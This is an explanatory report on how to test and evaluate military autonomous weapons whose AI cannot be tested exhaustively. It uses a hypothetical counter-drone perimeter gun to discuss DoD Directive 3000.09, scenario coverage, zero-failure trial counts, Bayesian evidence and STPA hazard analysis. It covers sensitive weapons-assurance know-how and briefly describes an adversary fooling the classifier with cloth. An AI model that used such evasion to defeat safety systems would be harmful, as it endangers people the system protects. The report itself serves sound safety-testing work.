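# Testing and evaluating military autonomous systems when their AI cannot be tested exhaustively

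## What is tested, who tests it, and why every case cannot be tried

Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about a system under stated conditions and judging the system against stated criteria. Armed forces do this with the weapons they buy. This is harder with autonomous systems, which, once activated, choose and carry out actions without continuous human control. Many of them contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A learned component gives the right answer on a new input only with some probability, and in use it will receive far more inputs than any test programme can try. Testers therefore have to judge the system from a small fraction of the situations it will face.

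### A gun on a base perimeter

One hypothetical example is a gun that guards the perimeter of a military base. A radar and a camera scan the sky, and a classifier (a learned component that sorts images into classes) labels each moving object as a drone, a bird, a crewed aircraft or unknown. The gun may fire only at drones, and only within a set sector, such as the 90 degrees that face open ground. A human supervisor watches a screen and can veto any engagement, but the gun can fire without the supervisor's approval.

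The US military wants such weapons at its bases quickly. After a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time" in a memorandum of 5 November 2026. Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". If a tester asks for another month of trials, that delay may well be recorded as a risk.

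The gun has both autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI), which people often confuse. Autonomy concerns who decides to act, while AI concerns how software arrives at an answer. A gun that fired at anything approaching faster than 20 metres per second would be autonomous without any learned component, whereas a program that suggests labels for an analyst's photographs has a learned component but no autonomy.

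The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The perimeter gun belongs to a subclass, operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, because a person can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. If the supervisor had to pick each drone before the gun could fire, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. Standing permission to shoot any quadcopter would not count as picking, because the department's definition of a "specific target group" excludes a general class or a particular model.

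### From image to gunfire

The gun perceives, decides and acts, and chance affects each stage differently. The radar's probability of detecting an object depends on the object's size, its range and the clutter behind it. The camera turns towards the object, and the classifier converts each image into scores, perhaps 0.93 for drone and 0.05 for bird. Hand-written rules then fire the gun if the drone score exceeds a threshold, the object is inside the sector and the supervisor has not vetoed the shot. Some rounds miss because of the turret, the ammunition or the wind.

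The classifier computes the score of 0.93 from the image, and only testing can show how many objects with that score really are drones. Once trained, a typical classifier returns the same scores each time it is given the same image. The uncertainty is mostly about which images it will receive and which of those it will misclassify. Training also adds some randomness. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models.

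As an invented example, suppose the radar detects 98 per cent of drones, the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of those, and the gun hits 70 per cent of the ones it fires at. The gun then stops about 65 per cent of drones (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70), even if the supervisor never vetoes a correct shot. These figures can be multiplied only if each comes from cases in which the earlier stages succeeded, under the same conditions. Fog, for example, degrades the camera image but barely affects the radar. Very small drones are harder to detect, label and hit, so an average over all drones would overstate how often the gun stops small ones.

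Mistaking birds for drones can matter more than missing drones. A classifier that mistakes one bird in a thousand for a drone would work well in an alarm, but if it controls a gun and 200 birds cross the sector each day, it will trigger a wrong decision to fire about once every five days. If a supervisor catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the gun will still fire at a bird about once every fifty days.

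A test of the learned component therefore cannot replace a test of the whole system. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers may examine the model on its own, but they must also examine it together with the other components, the people and the hardware. The department warns that engineers often compress or convert a model to run on the weapon's own computer, which can change its performance. A classifier that did well on a laboratory workstation may do worse on the processor inside the gun.

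### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental tests help engineers build the system. For the gun, a team might run the classifier on stored images, swing the turret to the edges of its sector, and fly known drones along fixed paths while instruments record the radar's detections and the classifier's scores. When something fails, the engineers change it and the team repeats the trial. The manufacturer does some of this work, and government test teams do more of it independently.

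Operational tests take place before fielding, with representative users operating the weapon under realistic conditions. Soldiers from a base security unit would now run the gun without engineers on a working perimeter, at night, with other radios transmitting, while an opposing team flies drones however it likes. The test assesses whether a unit with this gun can protect a base without shooting at things it should leave alone. A gun may pass every developmental trial and fail here because the supervisor cannot tell from the screen which of five objects it is about to engage.

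The Pentagon divides responsibility in the same way. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates developmental testing of autonomous weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the test plans for major programmes and others designated for the director's oversight. The military services carry out the tests.

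The Department of Defense's manual also provides for independent test data, which developers never see and which shares no items with the data they used to train or tune the model. This dataset is to include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can measure how the model performs under distribution shift, the difference between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use. The manual applies mainly to supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the correct labels. The department left out reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual clearly covers the gun's classifier, but it would not cover a gun that had learned by trial and reward when to shoot, though Directive 3000.09 would still apply to that gun.

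### What Directive 3000.09 requires of testing

Under the directive, the Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to undergo hardware and software verification and validation (checks that the designers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose), followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. They must give the same confidence that it will complete engagements within the time, area and other limits commanders intend, or else break off or ask the operator, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

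The department defines failure broadly, with causes that include human error, jamming, decoys, coding mistakes, cyber-attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and explicitly requires that the weapon still do its job. The directive doesn't give a number for sufficient confidence. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and in the meantime each test team has to argue for its own figure.

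Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from the parts working together. They must confirm that the AI meets its design requirements for robustness and that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. Any change made after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features.

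The perimeter gun is probably exempt from the directive's requirement that senior officials review a weapon before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend an installation with personnel by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks, if they engage materiel, not people. It is less clear whether a lone drone that only films the base counts as such an attack. The senior review can also be waived for urgent military need. Neither the exemption nor the waiver covers testing, which the Department of Defense requires however the military buys the weapon.

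All this comes from the directive's version of 25 January 2023, and as of December 2026 it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued a new one. On 5 June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The reviews are to account for rapidly evolving AI capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. On 23 September, 20 days after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by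 the Rules*, still described the senior review as a current requirement and listed revising the directive among the fashionable remedies for slow procurement. Anyone planning a test now should check the Pentagon's directives website before relying on the 2023 wording.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives practical advice on how to meet such requirements. The office that directs developmental testing published it as non-binding guidance, mainly for independent government test teams. It lists thirteen specific challenges and methods for addressing them. The challenges range from untestable requirements to components whose inner workings nobody can interpret. The guidebook covers military systems that act physically in the world, whether their AI comes from machine learning or complex programmed rules. It excludes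 simple automatic devices and decision aids that only advise a person.

### Counting the cases

Test adequacy and coverage is one of those thirteen challenges. Coverage is how much of the operating envelope the tests represent. The envelope is the stated set of places, conditions, tasks and opponents for which the military approves the system. A tester could begin to describe the gun's envelope with twelve factors: the drone's size, speed, altitude and direction of approach; the number of drones; light, visibility and wind; the background behind the target; bird activity; jamming; and friendly aircraft nearby. If each factor has only three levels, such as clear air, light fog and dense fog for visibility, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible scenarios.

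If a live trial takes twenty minutes, one trial of each scenario takes about twenty years of work, day and night. One trial is also too few when the outcome is a matter of probability, and ten of each would take two centuries. (How many trials a given claim needs is a statistical problem of its own.)

A computer simulation does much better at this size. At one second per scenario, a single machine can run all 531,441 in about six days, so twelve factors are manageable for a tester with a good simulator. But each additional three-level factor triples the count. Nineteen factors give more than a billion combinations, and twenty-six give more than two and a half trillion, which would take the same machine some 80,000 years, or ten thousand machines about eight years. The results would also be only as good as the simulation of conditions such as fog and birds.

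Three levels are crude for a continuous quantity such as visibility. A classifier that works in light fog and in dense fog may fail somewhere between them, when a drone's rotors blur but its body stays sharp. Testing ten levels of each of the original twelve factors would take a trillion scenarios and still leave the values between those levels untested.

The order of events matters too. A drone may vanish behind a tree line, a flock of birds may cross its path, or a second drone may appear while the turret is still turning. If one of these three events happens at each of ten moments in an engagement, there are 59,049 possible sequences. Combined with the original scenarios, they make about 31 billion cases.

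Adversaries add to the number of possible scenarios and, unlike weather, may also search for the ones in which the gun fails. An opponent who discovers that the classifier mistakes a drone with a strip of brown cloth for a bird will put brown cloth on every drone. A scenario that made up a tiny share of the test programme will then account for most of the attacks the gun faces. A low failure rate over randomly drawn scenarios therefore offers little protection against an opponent who chooses the scenario.

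The software also changes after it has been tested. Wood and Hamilton point out that fielded models benefit from retraining on fresh data from the theatre of war, and that even small changes to a dataset or training process can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing one version can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next. The old results are still partly useful because the barrel and the radar are the same, but testers cannot assume that the new classifier correctly handles every case its predecessor did.

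### Why samples used to be enough

Testers never tried every case with older weapons either. A conventional anti-aircraft gun can also be fired under countless combinations of range, wind, temperature and target speed. Armies accepted such guns after a limited number of firings because they had good reason to believe that the untested cases would resemble the tested ones.

One reason was that the flight of a shell follows known equations of gravity and drag. A tester who fires at 500 metres and at 1,500 metres can calculate what will happen at 1,000, and can check the calculation with a few extra rounds. The theory also predicts roughly where behaviour will change abruptly, as when a shell slows through the speed of sound. Conventional software is harder to predict from a few tests, because one wrong line of code can cause a failure at a single unusual value, but an engineer can read the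 code and find the branches that need a test.

A learned classifier uses millions of numerical weights to compute a score from an image. It provides neither the equation nor the readable branches, and no theory gives the score at one fog density from the scores at two others. Accuracy averaged over many images may well decline smoothly as fog thickens, but individual mistakes can occur where the average would not lead testers to expect them. The Department of Defense's manual states that AI models often depend on operating conditions in strong and "difficult-to-anticipate" ways. The department's guidebook warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

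The other support was the crew. A trained gunner who sees something strange holds fire, asks a colleague or telephones the control tower. Armies tested the machine on a sample of situations and relied on people to handle the rest, including situations no test planner had imagined. They also tested the gunners on only a sample, and trusted those who handled it sensibly to show some sense in other situations. That trust rests on long experience of how people generalise. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained classifier, which may identify thousands of drones correctly and then cause the weapon to fire at a kite.

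When an operator no longer controls the system continuously, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester, as the Department of Defense notes in the guidebook. The perimeter gun still has a supervisor, so some of the operator's support remains, but how much depends on the time available. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 600 metres in 20 seconds. With five drones in the air, the supervisor has four seconds for each. In that time, the screen must show what is wrong and the supervisor must believe it.

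Ballistics, the turret's motion and much of the radar's performance still follow physical models, so testers can sample them thinly, as they always have. Thin sampling is least justified for the classifier, so most of the range time and most of the simulated scenarios should be spent on it.

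## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose the testers want to show that the perimeter gun rarely mistakes a crewed helicopter for a drone. They unload the gun, fly a helicopter through its sector repeatedly, and record whether the software gives the command to fire. Each pass is a trial, and each command to fire is a failure. A hundred passes without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of one in 200, because a gun with that rate would produce the same record about 61 per cent of the time.

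### The zero-failure rule

If the gun fails with probability p on each pass, it gets through one pass safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose a small probability α, usually 0.05, as the risk they will accept of passing a gun that is too dangerous. They then fly enough passes that a gun with failure rate p would have at most that chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives the number of passes:

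n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in at most 1 in 100 trials, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.07. The rate of 1 in 100 is the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at that confidence level. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials needed is close to 3/p, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

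| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time to fly the clean trials, day and night, at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 14 months |

The 95 per cent describes the method. If testers applied it to many guns that each had a true failure rate of 1 in 100 passes, they would wrongly accept about 5 per cent of them. The figure doesn't mean that this particular gun has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

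The rule can also reject good guns. A gun that fails once in 500 passes has a fifth of the failure rate the testers allow, yet it has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 299 passes without a failure. A gun would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,800 to have a 90 per cent chance.

A plan that tolerates one failure is less likely to reject a good gun, but it takes more passes. The probability of zero failures plus the probability of exactly one, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, must now be no more than α. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, that takes 473 passes, and a plan that tolerates two failures takes 628. If the testers fly only 299 passes and see one failure, their upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they had seen none.

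The testers have to choose the plan before the first flight. Suppose they intend to stop at 299 passes, see one failure, and decide to carry on to 473. A gun that fails once in 100 passes can now be accepted with either no failures in 299 passes or one in 473, which raises its chance of acceptance from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. Adding more passes after each further failure raises that chance again.

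The more often a situation arises, the lower the failure rate must be. If 100 bases each have one gun and ten friendly aircraft pass each gun every day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means a wrong decision to fire somewhere every ten days. With a supervisor who catches nine in ten of these decisions, a gun still fires at a friendly aircraft every hundred days. Reducing that to once a century would require a failure rate of about 1 in 3.65 million. Demonstrating that rate would take almost 11 million passes without a failure, or more than four centuries of continuous flying.

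### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

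Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing time. They fitted a curve to records from an experiment on six programs, which showed the failure rate falling as programmers removed each bug. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on fewer than one in a thousand by the sixth bug. If the curve held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

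Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows this pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

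Redundancy may reduce the testing needed, but how much depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote once a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

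Testing can't establish that two versions fail independently either. If they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not show it. Researchers could measure joint failures in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli described. In it, 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that some inputs are harder than others. A second classifier using an infrared camera might help the gun, but both classifiers could fail on a small helicopter far away and low against a hillside.

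Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no useful knowledge beyond the test, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

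These results are about extreme requirements, and testing can settle more modest claims. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* likewise argues that prior testing can put a bound on the unsafe failure rate, though in practice the bound is too high for systems such as avionics. Military requirements may also be less strict than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a weapon's designers accept more risk from its own faults in exchange for more safety against the enemy, and that this safety often requires more complicated technology.

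### What 271 million driverless miles can show

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. One hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

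Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar death rates. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of showing an improvement. They considered even that optimistic, because the death rate for human driving changes over time. In the United States it had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

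*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a criterion for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters for a young fleet, but it doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. Nor does it much affect the 11 billion figure, because that many miles would include about a hundred deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be reasonably accurate.

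A decade later, Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance. Its published totals for its five operating areas add up to 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. At the 2013 national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the total would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars match that rate.

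The same miles are enough to measure the rate of more common events. Waymo reported 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies a benchmark of about 58 crashes and about three for Waymo. If the benchmark is right, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on Waymo's rate is below 15 per cent of the human rate. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the company claimed a reduction of 82 per cent for all crashes that caused an injury. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

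No military system gathers exposure on this scale. Every passenger trip in a robotaxi is a trial in the same traffic where the car will keep working, and Waymo's fleet added some 50 million miles in three months. A gun that defends a base perimeter does its real job only when someone attacks. Most of the time nobody does, so testers have to stage attacks with target drones and pilots on a closed range. There may also be only a few dozen guns, compared with thousands of robotaxis. In a war there are real attacks, but the opponent changes tactics, and often nobody knows afterwards what a detected object really was.

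Part of the gun's job, however, happens every day, because birds and friendly aircraft cross the sector even in peacetime. With the trigger disconnected, twenty guns could record their decisions for eight weeks and accumulate three gun-years of exposure. If none of them decided to fire at a bird or a friendly aircraft, the testers could claim fewer than one such mistake per gun per year. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, recommend something similar for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. The military would field the least risky functions first, under supervision, and record what the system would have done with the riskier ones. For the gun, this would add exposure to hostile drones only if some entered the sector during the trial.

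### When a trial counts for less than one

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that each condition occurs about as often in testing as it will in use.

Independence fails most obviously with video. Suppose the helicopter makes 30 runs and the camera takes 100 frames on each, so that the testers have 3,000 frames, all correctly classified. Consecutive frames show the same helicopter from nearly the same angle in the same light. If the classifier is right about one, it will probably be right about the next. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors on frames from the same run are unrelated and 1 if the frames are all right or all wrong together. With m frames per run, n frames are worth about

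n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, that is 3,000 divided by 30.7, or about 98. The testers may have hoped to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but their evidence supports only about 3 in 100.

Filming each run for longer hardly helps, because thirty runs with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent frames. The same 3,000 frames spread over 300 runs would be equivalent to about 811. The formula is an approximation when errors are rare, and the testers can't estimate ρ from a record with no errors, so they have to take a value from earlier data. A cautious team would count each run as one trial, which gives 30 clean trials and a bound of 9.5 per cent. Even the runs may be correlated if one pilot flew them all on the same sunny afternoon.

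Road deaths come in clusters too, because one crash can kill several people. The website Driverless Future therefore argued that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. Counting crashes lowers the human benchmark, so a fleet needs to drive more miles.

Changes to the system are harder to correct for. If engineers retrain the classifier after pass 2,000, the first 2,000 passes tested a classifier that is no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most mathematical models of debugging assume each fix works, but a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired version for a long time without failure. To support a 1 in 1,000 claim for the gun, testers would have to fly the six weeks of passes again after each retraining.

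The operational profile is how often each kind of situation is expected to occur in real use, and a failure rate means little without it. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) argued that test miles count only if self-driving cars drive them "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, tries to meet this condition by matching the human figures to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. But Waymo's cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is little evidence of how safely they would drive on other roads.

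Suppose the gun's classifier wrongly labels a helicopter once in 10,000 passes in clear air and once in 100 in fog. At a test range with fog 10 per cent of the time, the overall rate is about 1 in 900. At a coastal base with fog 40 per cent of the time, it is about 1 in 250. The testers can correct for this by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs at the base, provided they flew enough passes in fog. A simulator can also generate the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

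Testers can measure how often helicopters and birds appear, but neither correction works against an enemy who looks for the gun's weak spots, as with the brown cloth. The zero-failure rule is therefore much more useful for bounding how often the gun endangers friendly aircraft than how often an enemy gets past it.

The arithmetic is useful even though its assumptions usually fail. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025 that a claim that wouldn't be justified under ideal assumptions isn't justified under real conditions either, and that people still claim great safety from far too little evidence.

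### Using evidence from before the trials

The zero-failure rule leaves out what the testers already know about the gun before its first flight from simulator results, laboratory tests and the supplier's record with earlier systems. The same contributor described researchers who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem by calculating how much the test driving adds to what the developer could already claim. The contributor pointed out that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions first.

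Bayesian methods combine the two kinds of evidence. Before the trials, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and these probabilities form the prior. After the trials, the assessor multiplies each one by the chance that a system with that failure rate would produce the observed results, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Unlike the zero-failure rule, this method gives a probability that the particular gun is good enough.

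The prior that Littlewood and Strigini used has two numbers, a and b, and works like an imaginary record of a failures in b hours. After x real failures in t₀ real hours, the expected failure rate is (a + x)/(b + t₀). An assessor who starts with one imaginary failure in 2,000 hours and then sees 1,000 hours without failure arrives at an expected rate of one in 3,000 hours, and two thirds of those hours are imaginary. In a more extreme case that Littlewood and Strigini gave, an assessor who wants to claim even odds of a million hours without failure after a thousand-hour test essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins.

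Few people can honestly supply a whole set of prior probabilities. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only part of it, such as 80 per cent confidence that the gun meets its design goal of at most one failure in 10,000 passes. The method then fills in the rest as pessimistically as that statement permits. Suppose the testers want to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The worst case puts the 80 per cent exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad gun is most likely to survive the test. If θ is the starting confidence, ε the design goal and p the limit to be shown, n clean trials raise the probability that the gun is within the limit to at least

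θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The starting confidence could come from the supplier's record. Littlewood and Strigini cited a simple rule for the probability that a development method will succeed next time. If the method has succeeded in all k previous attempts, and the assessor knew nothing about it before those attempts, the probability is (k + 1)/(k + 2). For the gun, a success would be an earlier classifier that met the same goal of 1 in 10,000.

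| Earlier successes, with no failures | Starting confidence | Clean trials needed to reach 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 3 | 80 per cent | 1,731 |
| 8 | 90 per cent | 830 |
| 18 | 95 per cent | 0 |

A supplier with eight earlier successes could skip more than 2,100 of the 2,995 passes that the zero-failure rule requires, saving about a month of continuous flying. A supplier with no record would need more passes than the rule requires, because the assumptions are then pessimistic. The last row should worry anyone who has to approve the gun, because the claim there rests entirely on the supplier's reputation, with no passes flown.

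The supplier would also have to prove those successes. Showing that just one earlier classifier failed less than once in 10,000 passes takes 29,956 passes without a failure, and few suppliers will have such records. The new classifier must also resemble the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. They thought that most strong claims for development methods had little evidence to support them.

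Trials may not reveal a bad prior. Suppose the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident in the gun because it did well in a simulator, but the simulator left out the haze over the sea. After 830 passes without a failure, the assessor reports 95 per cent confidence. If the simulator results justified only 50 per cent, the assessor should report 68 per cent after the same passes. The flights are unlikely to expose the mistake, because even a gun that fails once in 1,000 passes has a 44 per cent chance of completing 830 without a failure.

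Experts with large budgets make such mistakes too. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and did not attribute this to bad intent. One easy safeguard is to report the flights separately. On their own, 830 clean passes rule out failure rates above about 1 in 277, and an official who sees that number beside the 95 per cent can ask what other evidence accounts for the difference.

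## Setting out what the system must do, and where

Before testers can count failures, someone has to define a failure and decide how rare it must be. Defining one was easy in the helicopter trials, because any command to fire was a failure. Much of the gun's behavior is harder to specify, such as what it should do when a drone flies in front of a helicopter, or when two drones arrive and it has time to shoot only one.

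The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing illustrates the difficulty of writing requirements with a robot arm that has to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If engineers write that the arm "shall not contact objects", it can't pick up the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, something not on the list will eventually enter the workspace. If they drop the requirement as untestable, the designer doesn't know what to build. A human worker would understand "don't bump into things" without explanation, but an engineer has to spell it out for a machine.

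### From the mission to a number

The gun's mission is to protect the base from drones without endangering anyone else. The team first breaks this into tasks: detect an object, identify it, decide whether to fire, hit the target, and stop firing when the supervisor vetoes the shot or the situation changes. It also records whether the software or the supervisor makes each decision. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, recommends describing each decision, the data behind it, and the environment it suits. For example, the software might decide to fire when the radar and camera both show a drone, but only over open ground in clear air.

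The team then states the operating envelope for each task. For firing, it might look like this:

| Condition | Approved range |
|---|---|
| Targets | One to three quadcopters, flying at up to 30 metres per second |
| Distance | 100 to 600 metres |
| Visibility | At least 2 kilometres |
| Wind | Up to 12 metres per second |
| Equipment | Radar and camera both pass their self-checks |
| Use | Armed only during an alert |

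Each limit needs a quantity that someone can measure at the base. Soldiers may disagree about what "light fog" means, but an instrument can show whether visibility is above 2 kilometres. (Enforcing these limits while the gun is running is a job for monitors.)

A narrow envelope makes the gun easier to test but may make it less useful. If the gun is not allowed to fire in fog, an enemy can wait for fog, so the base will need another defence on foggy days.

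Next, the team lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a shot at a helicopter, debris falling on a barracks, or a drone reaching the fuel store. It then chooses measures, which the Institute for Defense Analyses divides into three kinds, using a driverless lorry as an example. Measures of performance show whether the lorry does what its designers intended, such as braking within a set distance of a red light. Measures of effectiveness show how well it does its job, such as how close to the predicted time it arrives. Measures of suitability describe the conditions it needs, such as public roads and properly inflated tyres.

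Thresholds are set last and should be based on the harm the commander will accept. Suppose the commander will accept an average of one wrong decision to fire at a friendly aircraft in ten years, including any the supervisor would veto. If ten aircraft cross the sector every day, the failure rate can be no higher than 1 in 36,500. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 109,000 passes without a failure, or more than four years of continuous flying. If the base arms the gun only during alerts, when perhaps 100 aircraft a year cross the sector, the limit becomes 1 in 1,000 and 2,995 passes are enough. This restriction saves years of testing, but the trials must then resemble alerts, with drones and helicopters in the air together.

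### Finding hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A team that lists dangers from memory will mostly list obvious ones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding less obvious dangers. It treats an accident as a failure to control the system, so it can reveal accidents in which every part works as its designer intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

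The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be of anything the people involved value, and for the gun, one loss is the death of a helicopter's crew. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is "the gun fires while a crewed aircraft is within 50 metres of its line of fire", where the line continues past the target as far as the rounds can travel. A helicopter near the base is not a hazard in this sense, because the gun's designers can't prevent it. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint, which is that the gun must not fire when a crewed aircraft is that close to the line.

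In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The supervisor can veto the software's decisions, and the software commands the turret and the gun. The radar and camera send information to the software, which passes some of it to the supervisor's screen. The airfield's controllers radio the supervisor about departing helicopters, but nobody tells the software, so the diagram already shows a weakness.

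The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to the hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe and say that there are no others.

| How the command goes wrong | Software's command to fire | Supervisor's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doesn't cause this hazard, but may let a drone through | The supervisor doesn't veto while a helicopter is behind the drone |
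| Given | The software orders fire while a helicopter is behind the drone | Doesn't cause this hazard |
| Given at the wrong time | The software orders fire two seconds late, after a helicopter has entered the line of fire | The supervisor vetoes after the first rounds have left |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The software keeps firing as the turret follows the drone across the helicopter's path | The supervisor lifts the veto before the helicopter has passed |

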